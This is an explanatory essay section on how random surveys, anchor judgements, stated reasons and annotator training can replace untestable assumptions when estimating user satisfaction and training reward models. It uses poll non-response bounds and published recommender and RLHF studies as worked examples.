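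Companies do publish some disappointing results. Google's researchers reported that one of their rankers did no better than the baseline on Gmail and that corrections barely improved results on file storage, though both findings appeared in papers whose main results were positive. OpenAI released a model to the public, withdrew it, and then explained what had gone wrong.

The number of unpublished tests is unknown, so the worst-case bounds for silent users apply here too. If companies had run 100 debiasing tests and published ten, all favourable, the share of favourable results among all 100 could be from 10% to 100%.

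## What data can take the place of an assumption?

A company that wants to know what its silent users think can survey a random sample of them. It then no longer has to assume ignorability, because chance decides whose satisfaction goes into the data. Other kinds of data can replace assumptions about the scale of a score or the reason for a choice. Collecting any of these data takes money or effort, and each kind depends on a new assumption.

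### Asking users at random

Suppose the developer in the thumbs example picks one user in 50 at random, 200 in all, and asks whether an answer satisfied them. If everyone replies, P(T = 1 | X, Y*) is 0.02 for satisfied and dissatisfied users alike. The covariance that made IPS biased is then zero by design, and positivity holds too. If 110 of the 200 are satisfied, the estimated satisfaction rate is 55%, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 points.

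Now suppose only half of them reply. A user's satisfaction enters the data only if the developer asks and the user answers, so

P(T = 1 | X, Y*) = 0.02 × P(user answers when asked | X, Y*)

The developer knows the first factor exactly, but the second may depend on satisfaction, which would bring back the original problem. If 55 of the 100 who reply are satisfied, the satisfied share of all 200 could be anywhere from 27.5% to 77.5%. Sampling error widens this 50-point range to about 21% to 84%. As with the thumbs log, a larger sample wouldn't narrow the 50-point range, so the developer would do better to spend money on reminders or small payments to raise the response rate. A 95% response rate would cut the range to 5 points.

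Election polls have a much worse version of this problem. For a New York Times/Siena College poll in summer 2024, callers tried more than 113,000 voters and 1,532 took part, a response rate of 1.4%. Of those who chose between the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with a sampling margin of 2.5 points. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, recalculate this result without assuming anything about the people who didn't respond. They report the midpoint of the worst-case bounds and a *total margin of error*, the square root of the largest possible mean squared error:

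total margin of error = ½ × √(r²/N + (1 − r)²)

Here r is the response rate and N is the number of people who answered. The poll's result becomes 50.1% ± 49.3 points, where the margin is a root mean squared error. The usual margin of 2.5 points describes a 95% interval and would be 1.3 points as a root mean squared error. For the user survey with 100 replies, the formula gives 52.5% ± 25 points.

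Outside knowledge can narrow the margin. If between 30% and 70% of the people who didn't respond prefer Trump, the margin falls to 19.7 points. If they are at most 10 points less favourable to him than the people who did respond, the result is 49.5% ± 5.1 points. Weighting by age or education can't narrow the margin on its own, just as recording the topic didn't narrow the bounds for the thumbs ratings.

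Companies often weight their surveys anyway. TikTok places short surveys in its video feed, asking whether users liked a video or found it inappropriate. In *USM*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) found that users differed in how willing they were to answer. They trained a model to predict who would submit a survey, partly from how many surveys each user had submitted before, and weighted each answer by one over the predicted probability. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Traverse, Potter and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of weights for satisfaction surveys at Google. Both companies' weights again rely on ignorability, this time between people who answer and people who refuse.

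After TikTok launched its survey model, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57%, and the share of survey answers calling a video inappropriate by 2.06%. These figures suggest that surveys are useful for ranking videos. But they measure the effect of the whole system and count only users who chose to react, so they don't show that the weights corrected for refusals.

*User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that optional surveys can mislead even in a fully randomised comparison of two products. Suppose two versions of an assistant each satisfy half of their users. With the old version, 20% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied users answer the survey. With the new one, satisfied users still answer at 20%, but dissatisfied users tend to leave early, so only 10% of them answer. The survey then shows 50% satisfaction for the old version and 67% for the new one.

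Developers can also randomise what users see, for example by asking them to rate songs picked at random. This replaces assumptions about why users came across one song and not another. It burdens users more than a survey does because most random songs are poor recommendations.

Paid comparisons avoid that drawback, and the developer can give each pair a different probability of being selected. Frauen and colleagues derive the probabilities that give the most precise ranking of language models for a fixed budget. Their rule gives higher probabilities to pairs on which people disagree and pairs that strongly affect the ranking, lower probabilities to expensive pairs, and some minimum probability to every pair. In simulations, its errors were 4% to 15% lower than those of purely random selection, but the margins of error overlapped, so purely random selection seems to be nearly as accurate.

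### A small random sample and a large log

Two hundred answers are enough to estimate one overall rate, but a reward model needs estimates for many kinds of response. Developers may therefore want to use a small random sample to correct a large biased log.

*Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) uses a small random sample of ratings to correct for hidden confounding in recommender systems. Earlier methods, including AutoDebias, used random ratings only to tune the propensity and prediction models. Li and colleagues show that this can leave bias when there is a hidden confounder. They give every record in the biased log an extra weight, chosen so that the weighted loss on the log equals the average loss on the random sample. The method is intended to choose the most even weights that meet this condition, so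 that a few records don't dominate, but the printed formula has the wrong sign and would favour uneven weights. Training alternates between updating the weights and the recommender.

They prove that suitable weights exist and that the search for the best ones has a solution. They don't prove that the resulting recommender is accurate for each user and item, and they leave error bounds to future work. Such accuracy is hard to prove because matching one average leaves a lot undetermined.

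In the thumbs example, weighting by topic gave satisfaction rates of 30% for coding and 80% for poetry, or 55% overall. Suppose a random survey finds 65% overall because the true rate for coding is 50%. Extra weights that depend only on topic can raise the average to 65% by counting poetry ratings more and coding ratings less. The average is then right, but the estimate for coding is still 30%. Li and colleagues compute their weights from user and item features, which are much finer than topic, but records with the same features still get the same weight.

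The table shows how often each model ranked an item that users liked above one they disliked.

| Training | Songs | Coats |
|---|---|---|
| Biased ratings only | 0.727 | 0.747 |
| Random ratings only | 0.573 | 0.579 |
| Both, pooled | 0.730 | 0.750 |
| AutoDebias | 0.741 | 0.766 |
| AutoDebias with balancing | 0.749 | 0.772 |

The random sample had only 2,700 song ratings and 232 coat ratings, plus the same number for choosing settings. These were far too few to train a recommender on their own, but enough to improve one trained on the biased log. Balancing helped more at the top of the list, where it raised a score for the first five recommendations from 0.645 to 0.670 for songs and from 0.522 to 0.544 for coats.

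The method replaces ignorability with the assumption that the small sample represents the target population. These experiments can't test that assumption, because the test ratings come from the same random collection as the ratings used for the correction. If people who agree to rate random songs are more patient than other listeners, the same bias will affect both the correction and the test.

### Fixing the scale of a score

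Random sampling doesn't help with a score whose zero point and units are arbitrary. The two absolute judgements proposed in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, known as *anchors*, can settle both. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the thresholds for "acceptable" and "excellent", and let z₁ and z₂ be the points on a standard bell curve below which the shares of people giving each verdict lie. Then

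spread = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

average = τ₁ + spread × z₁

With the thresholds for "acceptable" and "excellent" at 0 and 1, if 69% of people find response A acceptable and 31% find it excellent, its average is 0.5 and its spread is 1. If the shares for response B are 60% and 40%, it has the same average but a spread of about 2. People comparing A with B would split evenly. Comparisons with other responses might show that opinions of B vary twice as much, but only the anchors show that most people find both acceptable.

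The method assumes that the thresholds mean the same thing for every response and that rewards follow a bell curve. A third threshold could test the bell curve assumption, but two can't, because some bell curve fits any two shares.

In the experiments, the anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges. On one of the four training sets, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the model trained with anchors reached 80.4% accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. On a second benchmark, accuracy fell from 59.3% to 58.2%. The gain on RewardBench may come partly from the judge's knowledge, since the models without anchors didn't receive its labels.

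With labels of this kind, the spread also cannot reflect disagreement between people, because the researchers gave each response one score and divided the scores at two thresholds. To measure human disagreement, a developer would have to ask several people about each response, which costs more.

### Asking people for their reasons

When two features always occur together, comparisons can't show which one people care about. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses written reasons to separate them. Its method, ReCouPLe, trains reward models for robots. In one task, the robot should pick up the larger of two cubes. The larger cube is always red during training, so a reward model can predict every choice from colour alone.

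ReCouPLe turns a reason such as "the cube is larger" into a direction in the model's internal representation. It splits the representation of each robot movement into a part along this direction and a part at right angles to it. Training then makes the first part account for the preference and, in the stricter version, makes the second part contribute equally to both options.

Every model was at least 94% accurate on new examples with the same colours. When the researchers swapped the colours, a model trained only on picking up the larger cube was 54% accurate at that task, and one that also learned a second task was 60% accurate. With reasons, accuracy was 82%, or 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons included one. In a harder test with images, where background colour was the misleading feature, reasons raised accuracy on one task from 11% to 90%. The 11% is far worse than guessing,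 which suggests the model without reasons had learned to follow the background.

The reasons in these experiments were always informative because the researchers generated them from the simulator's true reward. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to collect. The results show how useful correct reasons would be, but the experiments did not test whether people can supply them.

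The reasons annotators give may not be what caused their choices. In the choice-blindness experiment, some people gave reasons for preferring a response they had rejected, and those reasons can't have caused their choice. An annotator who is drawn to long answers may sincerely write that the chosen answer was more thorough. ReCouPLe would teach the model to attribute the choice to thoroughness, and nothing in the comparison would reveal the mistake.

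Stated reasons are safer as suggestions for what to test. If people say they chose an answer because it was thorough, the developer can show them new pairs in which the shorter answer is more thorough. In the cube example, a choice between a large blue cube and a small red one would show whether size or color mattered. Such tests require more comparisons, and they depend on the assumption that the edited responses differ only in the intended feature.

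### Training people to fit the model

When people don't choose the way a model predicts, developers usually change the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead tried changing how people choose in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). Participants compared short routes in a delivery game after learning its rewards, such as −1 for each move, +1 for a coin and +50 for reaching the goal.

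The researchers considered two main rules for choosing between routes. *Partial return* adds up the rewards along the route shown, while *regret* measures how far the route's decisions fall short of the best ones. Suppose each coin adds 1 point and each move subtracts 1. Route A collects two coins while moving three squares away from the goal, and route B moves three squares towards it. A scores −1 and B scores −3, so partial return favours A. But A ends six squares further from the goal than B, so B is better by 4 points overall and regret favours B.

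Showing participants the relevant totals, or teaching them to calculate the totals, made their choices fit either rule significantly better. Training on one game carried over to another for partial return but not for regret, perhaps because regret is tiring to calculate. Changing only the question had small effects. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices significantly towards partial return, but "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random events, a question designed to encourage a third rule significantly moved people towards regret instead.

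A closer fit between people's choices and the assumed rule didn't always produce a better reward model. People trained to use partial return followed it more closely than the control group, but their choices led to comparatively poor reward functions when the learning method assumed that rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to an identification problem.

The researchers say that their methods change how people express preferences but not the underlying rewards. That is reasonable in the game, because they defined the rewards and taught them to everyone. If a developer has already defined the target, such as factual accuracy under a written standard, training annotators to apply it is also just good measurement.

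If the target is what users themselves want, training people to choose as the model assumes may change what they judge. Someone asked which career advice has the better immediate outcome may choose encouragement, even if they would have chosen a warning when asked which advice they wanted. The training makes the assumption about how people choose more accurate, but the developer now has to assume that it didn't change what they were judging, and the model's better fit to their choices can't confirm this.

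### What a guarantee should report

Dominitz and Manski want pollsters to routinely report total margin of error. Developers who claim that an estimate is unbiased could similarly state its target, which assumptions hold by design, and how badly the others can fail before the conclusion changes.

The table compares three ways of supporting the claim that most users are satisfied, meaning that most would say so immediately after reading an answer. Each survey asks 200 randomly chosen users, and we assume that everyone who responds does so honestly.

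| | Thumbs ratings, weighted by topic | Survey, half answer | Survey, 95% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds by design | Nothing | Random choice of whom to ask | Random choice of whom to ask |
| Still assumed | Within each topic, raters resemble non-raters | People who answer resemble people who refuse | People who answer resemble people who refuse |
| Estimate | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Sampling error (95%) | ±10 points | ±10 points | ±7 points |
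| Bounds without the assumption | 4% to 94% | 27.5% to 77.5% | 52% to 57% |
| Λ at which the claim could fail | 1.25 | 1.2 | None |

The last two rows leave out sampling error. The survey that half of users answer has much narrower bounds than the thumbs ratings, but the claim is about as fragile, because it fails if 55% of satisfied users and 45% of dissatisfied users answer. When 95% of users answer, no difference between them and those who refuse could bring satisfaction below half. Sampling error still could with only 200 users, but the developer can reduce it by asking more people.
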